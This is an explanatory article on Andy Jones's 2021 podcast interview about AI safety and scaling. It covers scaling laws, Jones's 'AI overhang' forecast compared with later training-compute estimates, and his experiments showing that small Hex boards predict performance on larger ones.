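# Andy Jones on AI safety and the scaling hypothesis (Towards Data Science Podcast, 2021)

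## What is the episode, and what claim does it discuss?

*AI Safety and the Scaling Hypothesis* is episode 86 of the Towards Data Science Podcast, an interview show about data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It came out on 2 June 2021. The host, Jeremie Harris, interviews Andy Jones, then an independent researcher in London. The published description centres on the claim that researchers without large budgets can still do useful work on AI safety if the abilities of small AI systems predict those of large ones. The field aims to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing serious harm.

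Harris was then helping to run SharpestMinds, a mentorship startup for data scientists, and the podcast had turned towards AI risk. The guest before Jones was Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute appeared a week after Jones. Harris (2021) recounts in *The Inner Alignment Problem* that Hubinger put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction above 50 percent. The next guest, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, was sceptical about such risks. Harris later co-founded an AI safety company, Gladstone AI, and the podcast ended in October 2022.

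Jones argued in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, "Are we in an AI overhang?", that companies could afford far larger AI systems than anyone had built. Harris singles out a newer work, the April 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). In it, Jones lists a London address and no institution, and thanks the grant-maker Survival & Flourishing for funding. The podcast's page for the episode has a description but no transcript, so this account of the episode's argument relies on the description.

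### The argument in the description

Harris starts with GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI announced in May 2020 and then opened to outside programmers. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only on this task, which Harris compares to autocomplete, yet it could translate, write code and essays, and answer questions. Before GPT-3, each of those jobs had needed its own system.

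Harris attributes GPT-3's abilities to its size. Its design, a kind of neural network called a transformer, was fairly standard by then, but it had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the next largest system. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, had 1.5 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and training repeatedly changes them slightly to improve the network's predictions. Harris presents GPT-3 as the latest in a long line of results in which simple techniques gained new abilities when run at a larger scale.

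Independent safety researchers wanted to find out how advanced AI systems work and what their most dangerous behaviours might be, but they could not afford a system to study. By some estimates, Harris writes, OpenAI spent as much as $5 million on training GPT-3, so only companies like Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had been able to experiment with such models. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) used the same figure to argue nearly the reverse, that GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of governments and large firms, which could afford much bigger models. Both are right, and together they make the problem worse, because a rich company could spend a hundred times as much on a model while one person on a grant could not come close to the original $5 million.

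In his paper, Jones trained many small neural networks to play the board game Hex and found that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Harris infers that, "at least in some contexts", researchers can predict the capabilities of large AI systems from those of smaller ones. This seems to Harris to give independent researchers a way to contribute, since they could run cheap experiments whose findings apply to systems like GPT-3 if the result generalizes.

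The claim depends heavily on that "if". Hex is not language, and Jones predicted playing strength, whereas the researchers Harris has in mind want to know about dangerous behaviour. The link to safety also comes more from Harris than from the paper. Jones writes about researchers in general, who were falling behind because of the cost of the best models, and he attaches the same condition. He says that if the phenomenon proves general, people could help to understand problems too big for them to study directly.

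### What a scaling law measures

The idea of predicting large systems from small ones is older than the work on Hex. It comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data or compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications on decimal numbers. For long training runs they often use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. Branwen points out that this was only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

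For language models the usual measure of performance is the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text. At each step the model spreads its probability over all the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words). If it gave a high probability to the token that really came next, the loss at that step is small. If it gave a low one, the loss is large. Averaged over a great deal of text that the model did not see in training, the loss turns out to fall along a simple curve as compute grows:

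L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Branwen takes a = 2.57 and b = 0.048 from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which measures C in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's compute was 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula gives a loss of 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048), or about 1.73. A model with a thousand times the compute should reach 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048), or about 1.24. OpenAI calculates the loss with natural logarithms, so it can be converted into a probability. A loss of 1.73 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 18 percent, and a loss of 1.24 would raise that to about 29 percent.

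Because b is so small, the gains come slowly. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about a tenth, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. But the gains are steady, and the formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A researcher can therefore train a handful of small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

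Such lines had a short but decent record by 2021. Jones traces modern interest in them to Joel Hestness and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that the loss of language models followed a power law (a formula of the type above) in the amount of training data. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues improved the fit by including model size, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI added compute. Other researchers found laws of the same form, with different constants, for several kinds of generative model, including video models. GPT-3 tested the trend by using far more compute than the models Kaplan's group had used to draw their lines, and the trend held. Branwen had expected it not to, because he took the results of several earlier large models as a hint that the curve was starting to bend.

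A scaling law is a pattern fitted to measurements, not a law of nature. It describes models whose size and data grow along with their compute, and a model that is too small or trained on too little data will do worse than the formula predicts. The formula's constants vary by type of task, and it doesn't rule out a bend in the line beyond the last measured point.

### From the law to the hypothesis

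The scaling hypothesis claims that simple learning methods become generally capable when they have enough compute, data and model size. This is a much bigger claim than a scaling law, which forecasts a number and doesn't cover translation, programming or reasoning. Someone could accept every measured curve and still doubt that further scaling would produce general intelligence. Harris's case for cheap experiments depends mainly on the measured scaling laws. The hypothesis makes those experiments urgent, because if it is true, the systems that independent researchers cannot afford are also the ones most likely to become dangerous.

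Branwen's essay is an early and very confident statement of the scaling hypothesis. It defends a strong form, in which researchers who have an architecture that scales can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. Harris came close to this view. In his introduction to a 2022 episode of the podcast, *Advanced AI may tend to seek power by default*, he wrote that studies by the top laboratories seemed to show scaling as an open-ended process with "no clear limit".

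Branwen explains why better guessing of the next word should lead to something like intelligence by following a model through its training, this time measuring the loss in bits per character, where lower is better. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" gets the model to about 5, and learning which words exist gets it to 3 or 4. Around 2, sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, the output sounds human for a few sentences but then contradicts itself, for example by having a dead character reappear alive. People doing the same task reach roughly 0.7. Branwen argues that to close the remaining gap, a model has to get right whatever it still gets wrong, including cause and effect, what other people know, and whether ice cream in a freezer melts or freezes.

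Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in ability. Branwen's example is a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader spots the mistake at once, but a model that always picks the right pronoun has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that picks at random. The abilities that matter most may come from the last small reductions in loss, where the graph looks almost flat.

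Branwen writes "I don't know" about what a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would be able to do. As far as Branwen knew, nobody had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's new abilities would appear either. The essay's attempt to estimate the next step also contains an error. Branwen says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and wonders what a further fall of about 30 percent would bring. But the 3.3 uses a base-2 logarithm and the 1.73 a natural one. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall to GPT-3 was closer to a quarter. Even that comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different test texts. If anything, the correction helps Branwen's case, since another thousandfold increase in compute would then bring a step at least as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

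The essay includes a good objection to its own thesis, which is that a perfect predictor of text may have to be intelligent, but this may be of no practical use. Computer scientists already had recipes that solve AI on paper, such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, but running them would take a computer larger than the universe. Next-word prediction might also fail in practice. It might need more text than exists, the networks might be the wrong kind and stop improving whatever their size, or they might keep absorbing facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. Branwen found the argument for prediction unconvincing for years on roughly these grounds, and changed position because of GPT-3, which learned new tasks from a few examples at a cost that a company could bear. This showed that the method can produce something general without an impossibly large computer.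 In 2020, it was much weaker evidence about how far the method would go, because each of these obstacles could still have appeared as models grew.

By Branwen's account, DeepMind held a weaker version of the hypothesis. Its researchers expected to find the right algorithms one at a time, roughly as a brain has parts for memory, exploration and planning, and to enlarge each part once it worked. They valued compute partly as a tool for finding those algorithms. *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement by the AI company Anthropic, also includes improved algorithms, alongside data and computation, among the main ingredients of predictable progress. The difference between the two versions affects how much researchers can learn about large systems from small ones. If the strong version is right, small and large models share the same design, and researchers can study it at either scale. If DeepMind's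 version is right, they can still use a small copy of one part to forecast a bigger copy, but the behavior of the whole system will depend on parts that nobody has invented yet.

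## Why did Jones think much larger AI systems were close, and was he right?

Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how much better a larger model would be, but not whether anyone will pay for it. Jones addressed that question in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published on 27 July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. By an overhang he meant a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. When somebody does realise, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that this was the situation in 2020. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

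Jones thought that big technology companies could easily afford much larger models and would soon build them. He was right that they could afford them, but they did not build them as soon as he expected.

### What a model 100 times larger would cost

Jones used the common estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's compute and guessed that staff had cost another $10 million, based on the length of the paper's author list. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital equipment, or $120 billion in total. A hundred times GPT-3's compute would cost $500 million at the same price, so even a $1 billion budget would be only about 1 percent of the three companies' annual spending. Waymo, the self-driving car business of Google's parent company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought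 was much further from market. He thought the only obstacle was that executives still treated language models as "cutesy blue-sky research".

He also worked out a price for compute itself. The $5 million estimate assumes Nvidia's V100 chips, at $10,000 each, running at 30 teraflop/s (30 trillion operations per second). It takes about 33 of them to reach one petaflop/s, and if the buyer writes them off over a year, the cost per day is:

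$10,000 × (1,000 ÷ 30) ÷ 365 ≈ $913

Jones rounded this to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which would cost about $3.6 million at that price, in the same range as the estimate he started from.

Jones thought the real price could be much lower. He said that Nvidia's cloud contracts raised the cost about tenfold, and that the 30 teraflop/s figure left out the V100's tensor cores, which are circuits designed for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, cost about $1,000 and reached 125 teraflop/s with its tensor cores. Eight of those make a petaflop/s for $8,000, or about $22 a day over a year, and Jones set his floor at $25 a day. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost about $91,000 to train. He didn't believe anyone could train a model that cheaply, because then something like GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner,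 but the floor suggested that $1 billion might buy a good deal more than a hundredfold increase.

In the post, Jones then considers a thousandfold increase, again for about $1 billion per model. That figure is rounded optimistically, since a thousand times GPT-3's compute is 3.64 million petaflop/s-days, which would cost $3.6 billion at the V100 price. The companies he had in mind could have paid that too.

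### Why had nobody done it already?

The first commenter on the post asked why Google hadn't already trained such a model, since it had invented the transformer and its managers were not stupid. Perhaps Google had one in secret, or perhaps engineers had to train a model with 100 billion parameters to learn how to train one with a trillion.

Branwen replied that Google had no such model because its researchers did not believe in scaling. Branwen thought Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI groups, was too practical to gamble on it, and DeepMind preferred its piece-by-piece approach. OpenAI's competitors could easily find the money, Branwen wrote, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions". This answer supports Jones's view that much larger systems were affordable, but it undermines his view that they were close, since people who thought scaling was wrong would not fund it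 just because they could afford to.

Jones expected executives to be convinced quickly, because they would soon ask why a competitor had a transformative capability that their own company lacked. Another commenter replied that carmakers had been slow to switch to electric cars even though they had been able to see for 15 years that these were the future. A third asked whether there was more than a 30 percent chance that Google was right and that a much larger model would not earn back its cost within about five years. Jones agreed that there was, but said a company would be "pants-on-head loony" not to spend a billion on the other 70 percent, given a prize worth trillions. His expected-value reasoning is sound, but it would only persuade executives who already accepted odds of around 70 percent, and Branwen had argued that they did not.

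One reader in the thread worried that Branwen's reply amounted to a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with OpenAI. The LessWrong moderator who promoted the post decided that it added little risk, because plenty of people in machine learning already held the same view. But if other groups were held back by a lack of conviction, arguing the case in public could have been harmful.

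Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones replied that he now found his post "pretty 'shrill'" and that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model 10 times larger within 18 months, but he thought a hundredfold jump in that time was very unlikely. He had assumed his reaction to GPT-3 was roughly typical, but it was an outlier, and he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to turn their career towards AI safety because of it. He later went to work at Anthropic, and *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong includes his answers to applicants' questions about its hiring.

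Jones still maintained that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, which left an overhang of several orders of magnitude, but he wrote that convincing the people with the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this. He wrote this nine months after the post, in late April 2021, about five weeks before the podcast episode came out, so he had publicly given up his original timing by the time listeners heard him.

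### When the larger models arrived

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Its estimates for the later models that set records for training compute compare with that as follows.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Months after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | 20 |
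| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 68 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | 40 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,100 | 55 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 | 59 |

Even Jones's cautious forecast of April 2021, that a model would reach ten times GPT-3's training compute within eighteen months, narrowly failed. By October 2022, the largest published models, PaLM and its offshoot Minerva, had used eight or nine times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 passed the tenfold mark five months later. The hundredfold model that Jones had expected within months took more than three years.

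These dates depend on estimates, because OpenAI and Google have not published how much compute they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI rates its figures for both models as low-precision. But Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of data used to train it. That model came out in July 2024 and used about 120 times GPT-3's compute. So if the Gemini figure is too high, the date when a model first reached 100 times GPT-3's compute moves later by seven months at most.

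GPT-3 doesn't seem to have caused a jump in compute growth. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a hundredfold increase at that rate takes just under three years. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering 2010 to May 2024, found growth of four to five times a year. Extending the old trend in 2020 would have given a better forecast than Jones's. Fivefold growth a year means doubling about every five months, and part of Jones's mistake was believing that compute was doubling every three and a half months, which would have brought a hundredfold increase in 23 months.

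The evidence on cost supports Jones much better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI quotes that remark and estimates the model's compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over 100 times GPT-3's. If both figures are about right, the increase that Jones priced at $1 billion cost a few percent of that four years later, and compute cost about $100 per petaflop/s-day, closer to his floor of $25 than to his starting price of $1,000. The compute figure is rough, because Epoch inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, a method with an average error of about a factor of two. Nobody could buy compute at that price in 2020, but Jones's argument didn't depend on it being so cheap.

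If money wasn't the obstacle, Branwen's explanation looks fairly good. Two years after GPT-3, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes several organisations that have built their own versions of it, and says that DeepMind and Google Brain have made scaling a priority. Branwen still expected the giants to be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. A later annotation calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and its popularity was a "Sputnik moment" for the other companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind to build a rival, Gemini. A year after ChatGPT, the merged group produced the first model past 100 times GPT-3. "Months" was therefore not a bad guess for how fast a frightened company could move. Jones expected GPT-3 to cause the fright,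 but it mostly impressed programmers and researchers, and the fright came later from ChatGPT, which the public used.

The largest training runs have grown unevenly since then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025, after the very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed. Growth later resumed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for training GPT-6 Astra, about 3,000 times as many as for GPT-3.

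Spending has gone well beyond anything in the post. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Parekh, discussing the draft filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, puts the company's compute bill at $750 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecasts nearly $700 billion of capital investment by the largest cloud companies for 2026. Jones's $100 billion covered three companies and included their research. Most of this money goes on running models for customers, experiments and future capacity, so these figures don't show what a single training run costs.

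### Which of the limits mattered?

Jones knew that money might not be enough, and the most immediate of the other obstacles he listed was the scaling law itself. OpenAI's researchers expected their curve to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Jones guessed that the predicted breakdown came from running the experiments on passages of only 1,024 tokens, and that models reading longer passages would have more to learn. He was uneasy that nobody else had mentioned the problem. A commenter replied that the estimate was very vague and that the breaking point could lie anywhere between 10,000 and a million petaflop/s-days. Developers have since passed that whole range, with GPT-4 using about 240,000 and Grok 4 about 5.8 million. Progress did not stop at 10,000, though outsiders cannot check whether the original curve held all the way, and GPT-4.5 is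 a reason to doubt that every increase in compute was worthwhile.

Jones partly foresaw how data would matter. He assumed that the amount of text a model needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books would supply that many words, and he said he would be surprised if data were the limit. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with slightly less compute than its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla performed better with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens against 300 billion). DeepMind concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, and Chinchilla itself used 20 tokens per parameter.

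Growing parameters and tokens in equal proportion is the same as Jones's square-root rule, but his token estimate was too low because he started from GPT-3, which had seen fewer than two tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have about 1.6 trillion parameters and need about 32 trillion tokens, three times as many as he estimated. This did not prevent anyone from reaching that scale, but it meant that larger models would have fewer parameters and more training data than his rule implied. Branwen predicted in 2022 that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model to use all of its parameters on every token. People who trained large models had been telling another commenter on Jones's post that models with 100 trillion parameters would arrive before 2030, but there was much less reason to build one after Chinchilla.

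Of the limits, chip supply should have made Jones most doubtful about "months". By his estimate, GPT-3 took the equivalent of 500 V100s for a year, about 1 percent of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in a quarter. A project 100 times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales, and he expected several companies to try at once. He noted that this could use up the supply and that Nvidia would struggle to increase production within months. In 2022 Branwen described a continuing chip shortage, with five-year-old V100s in heavy use. Axios reports that compute still falls short of demand despite record investment, and in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. This limit is hard to separate from the lack of conviction, because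 a company that believed in scaling in 2020 could have ordered its chips then.

Jones also worried about networking, since connecting 500,000 chips is a different challenge from connecting 500. He said he didn't know enough about distributed training to judge how serious the problem was. Engineers did find ways around it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters of machines. Individual data centers have also grown much larger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. At that rate, it could finish a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute in about three weeks.

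The economic worry was commoditization, in which many companies build similar models, competition drives profits towards zero, and nobody wants to spend $1 billion on a training run. Jones thought this would not matter much while there was so much human work for the models to take over. He was less sure in a later exchange with Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast of AI timelines. He called his beliefs "strangely bimodal" because $1 billion runs seemed plausible if AI companies could keep competitors out, but the outlook was quite different if they could not. Cotra expected something in between, most likely a few large firms. So far that is roughly what has happened, and those firms have increased their spending on compute while competing with each other.

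Running costs did not limit larger models in the way Jones considered, and his estimate of them was probably too high. He calculated that GPT-3 produced about 500 pages per dollar, so a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, which he still thought cheap. But running costs depend on a model's parameters, not on the compute used to train it. By his own square-root rule, a thousandfold increase in training compute means only about 32 times as many parameters, and a price of around 6 cents a page. Epoch AI has since found that the cost of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Total running costs keep rising because people use the models so much more.

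Jones did not list electricity, which is now one of the main constraints that forecasters study. Epoch AI estimates that the data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is at least 30,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3, so power leaves room for growth well beyond the scale Jones discussed.

### What Jones expected at 1,000 times GPT-3

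Jones thought the future depended on whether a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities. He thought this was plausible. If so, ordinary markets would fund larger models until the largest cost a substantial share of world output. Another thousandfold increase, to about $1 trillion per model, was possible in theory, though he doubted that markets could invest on that scale without much larger companies or governments. The Apollo programme had taken a share of the American economy that would be worth about $1 trillion today. If the models could also design better algorithms and hardware, he expected the world economy to double within four years. If the thousandfold model could not compete with people, the world would have "merely HyperGoogle", and progress would slow to the pace of improvements in chips.

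Developers passed that scale in early 2025, and neither description fits very well. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A research institute's work is only one kind of job, but a model that was obviously superior across the economy should have passed. Yet progress did not slow to the pace of chip improvements, and demand that grows tenfold a year is hard to explain if the models are just a better search engine. Jones assumed that investors would wait for clear superiority before committing enormous sums, but they didn't, and Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

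## What did Jones's experiments with the board game Hex show?

Harris's case for cheap experiments depends on Jones's Hex paper. Earlier studies of scaling laws compared models of different sizes on the same problem. Jones also varied the size of the problem by changing the size of the board. He did all the training on rented gaming graphics cards in about 500 hours of card time, or three weeks on a single card.

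### How the experiment worked

Hex is a game for two players, who take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board. Each player owns two opposite sides, and the first to join theirs with an unbroken chain wins. The strategy is complex despite the simple rules, and computers only overtook people on large boards in 2020. Jones chose the game mainly because a researcher can make it harder by using a bigger board. It also runs fast on a graphics card and lacks the minor rules of chess and Go, such as castling in chess, that complicate the code and cause bugs.

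To train players, he wrote his own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for teaching a neural network a two-player game without human examples. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and replies, and finds better moves than the network would alone. The program plays against itself using the search, and training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's results. The improved network then makes the next round of searching better. Repeating this takes the program from random moves to superhuman play.

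Jones trained about 200 networks this way, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at intervals during training so that he had players of every strength. He then had each pair of copies play 1,024 matches, about 700 million in all.

He turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess tournaments use. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then:

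chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger player about a 91 percent chance. Only differences matter in this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones set it at the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so weaker players have negative ratings. An agent rated −50 is nearly perfect and would win about 43 percent of its games against MoHex. Jones's best agents were roughly level with MoHex over 128 games, so his training reached the top of the scale. On a 9×9 board, reaching −50 took a little under three hours on one graphics card.

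A known weakness of Elo ratings is that they assume players can be ranked by skill. They would be meaningless in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another.

### One formula for seven boards

For each board, Jones plotted ratings against training compute and kept only the best rating at each level of compute. This upper edge is the compute frontier. On all seven boards it had the same shape. It was flat while the agents played no better than randomly, then climbed in a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale), then went flat again at perfect play. One formula fitted the climb on every board:

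Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · b − 4400

C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board. The rating ranges from that of random play, estimated in the fit as 570 − 270 · b, to zero, the rating of perfect play.

To find the compute for perfect play on a 9×9 board, set Elo to zero. Then 510 · log₁₀(C) must equal 430 × 9 + 4400 = 8,270, so log₁₀(C) is about 16.2 and C is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 20 million times as much. On a 10×10 board the total becomes 8,700 and C comes to 1.1 × 10^17, which is seven times more. Each extra row and column multiplies the bill by seven again. The same arithmetic gives these values for four of the boards:

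| Board | Elo of random play | Compute at which play starts to improve (FLOP) | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7.0 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

The table's two middle columns don't match the paper's text. Jones writes that each increase in board size quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play and adds 500 Elo to the distance between random and perfect play. His fitted parameters give a factor of about 2.1 and an increase of about 270 Elo. The figures in the text also conflict with each other. If each increase in board size multiplies the compute for the first improvement by four and the compute for perfect play by seven, then at about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, the distance grows by only about 120 Elo, not 500.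 The table therefore uses the fitted parameters. The text's figures for the slope and the sevenfold growth, on which the main result depends, do agree with those parameters.

The slope also shows how much extra compute helps. Doubling a player's compute adds 510 × log₁₀(2), or about 154 points, and a player with that lead wins about 71 percent of games. Jones gives this as roughly two thirds, and he was struck by its resemblance to a toy model that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out to him. In the toy model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 10 numbers and the other draws 20, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins exactly two thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex agent is in effect a pool of strategies that grows with compute, and the agent with the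 best strategy wins.

Jones said that on his evidence the toy model's agreement with his formula could only count as serendipity. The agreement also gets worse as the difference in compute grows. Against an opponent with ten times the compute, the weaker player wins one game in 11 in the toy model but one in 20 by his formula.

Jones was more interested in how smooth the results were. Before starting, he hadn't known whether ability would jump when a network learned a key idea, or whether some ideas would help only on boards above a certain size. He saw neither effect, though he acknowledged that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

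### How well did small boards predict large ones?

To test this, Jones fitted the formula to only the smallest boards and compared its predictions with the frontiers he had measured on the larger ones. The errors started small and shrank exponentially as he added more boards to the fit. Such a forecast can save a lot of compute, since perfect play on a 7×7 board takes about a fiftieth as much as on a 9×9 board.

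This was a somewhat easier test than a real forecast, because Jones fitted his curves after training on every board and tried several kinds of formula before settling on this one. He also knew where each curve would end, because MoHex already played perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which is why he stopped at that size. Seven board sizes isn't many, even if the compute needed for perfect play grows about 100,000-fold from the smallest to the largest. Extending the formula to a 19×19 board, the size used for Go, gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 14 times the compute used to train GPT-3. That number deserves little trust, and there is no perfect player to check it against.

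### Do other games behave the same way?

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, the best ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, up to perfect play.

They also showed that this straight line is equivalent to a power law. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so if a player's rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in compute, its underlying playing strength grows as compute to the power c/400. A player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Jones's slope for Hex corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3, and Christiano's toy model to exactly 1. Neumann and Gros measured 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, so a player with double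 the compute wins only about 59 percent of the time in those games.

So the form of the law carried over from Hex, but with different exponents. Someone who used the Hex slope to plan a Connect Four project would have expected more than twice the rating gain that extra compute actually produced. Neumann and Gros did not know why the exponents differ. The cause might be the games or the networks, because Jones varied both the depth and width of his networks while they kept the depth fixed. They also extended their curve to DeepMind's original Go and chess systems, which suggested that DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute it used. But those systems play much bigger games and use a different kind of network, so Neumann and Gros left the question open.

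In later work, Neumann and Gros found games where the pattern breaks. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they looked for a reason why AlphaZero scales smoothly at all. Zipf's law says that the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. They found nearly the same pattern in the board positions that AlphaZero meets, because every game passes through the opening and most later positions turn up in very few games. Networks learned positions roughly in order of frequency, even though the common ones are harder to judge. A larger network learns more of the rare positions, but each additional one comes up less often, which would explain why performance improves steadily but each gain takes a larger increase in network size.

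In Checkers and in Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, because Oware agents with different training settings got higher ratings. Neumann and Gros think ratings fell because both games remove pieces as they go on, so many different games end in the same few positions, which become common in the training data. The largest Oware networks learned the easy endings very well but got worse at openings, which matter far more.

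Hex players only add tokens to the board, as in Connect Four and Pentago. If Jones had happened to pick Checkers, the results from his small networks might well have suggested gains that the large ones didn't achieve. His frontier keeps the best agent at each level of compute, so it would have levelled off instead of dropping, but the forecast would still have been wrong. The results for small Checkers networks gave no obvious warning of this. Neumann and Gros found the clue in the game's structure only after they had seen the large networks fail.

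### Trading training for search

While working on the main result, Jones found a second one by following up a suggestion from Jared Kaplan. All his agents had examined 64 positions per move, both in training and in the rated matches. The search in a match can be a different size from the search in training, so he took agents trained on the 9×9 board and let them examine from 1 to 512 positions per move. The same network was much stronger when it searched more. An agent could therefore reach a given rating through more train-time compute, which is used once, or more test-time compute, which is used on every move.

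Training and test-time compute traded off at a steady rate. With ten times more training, an agent needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to play just as well, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected test-time compute to be a much weaker substitute for training, since there is so little of it. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

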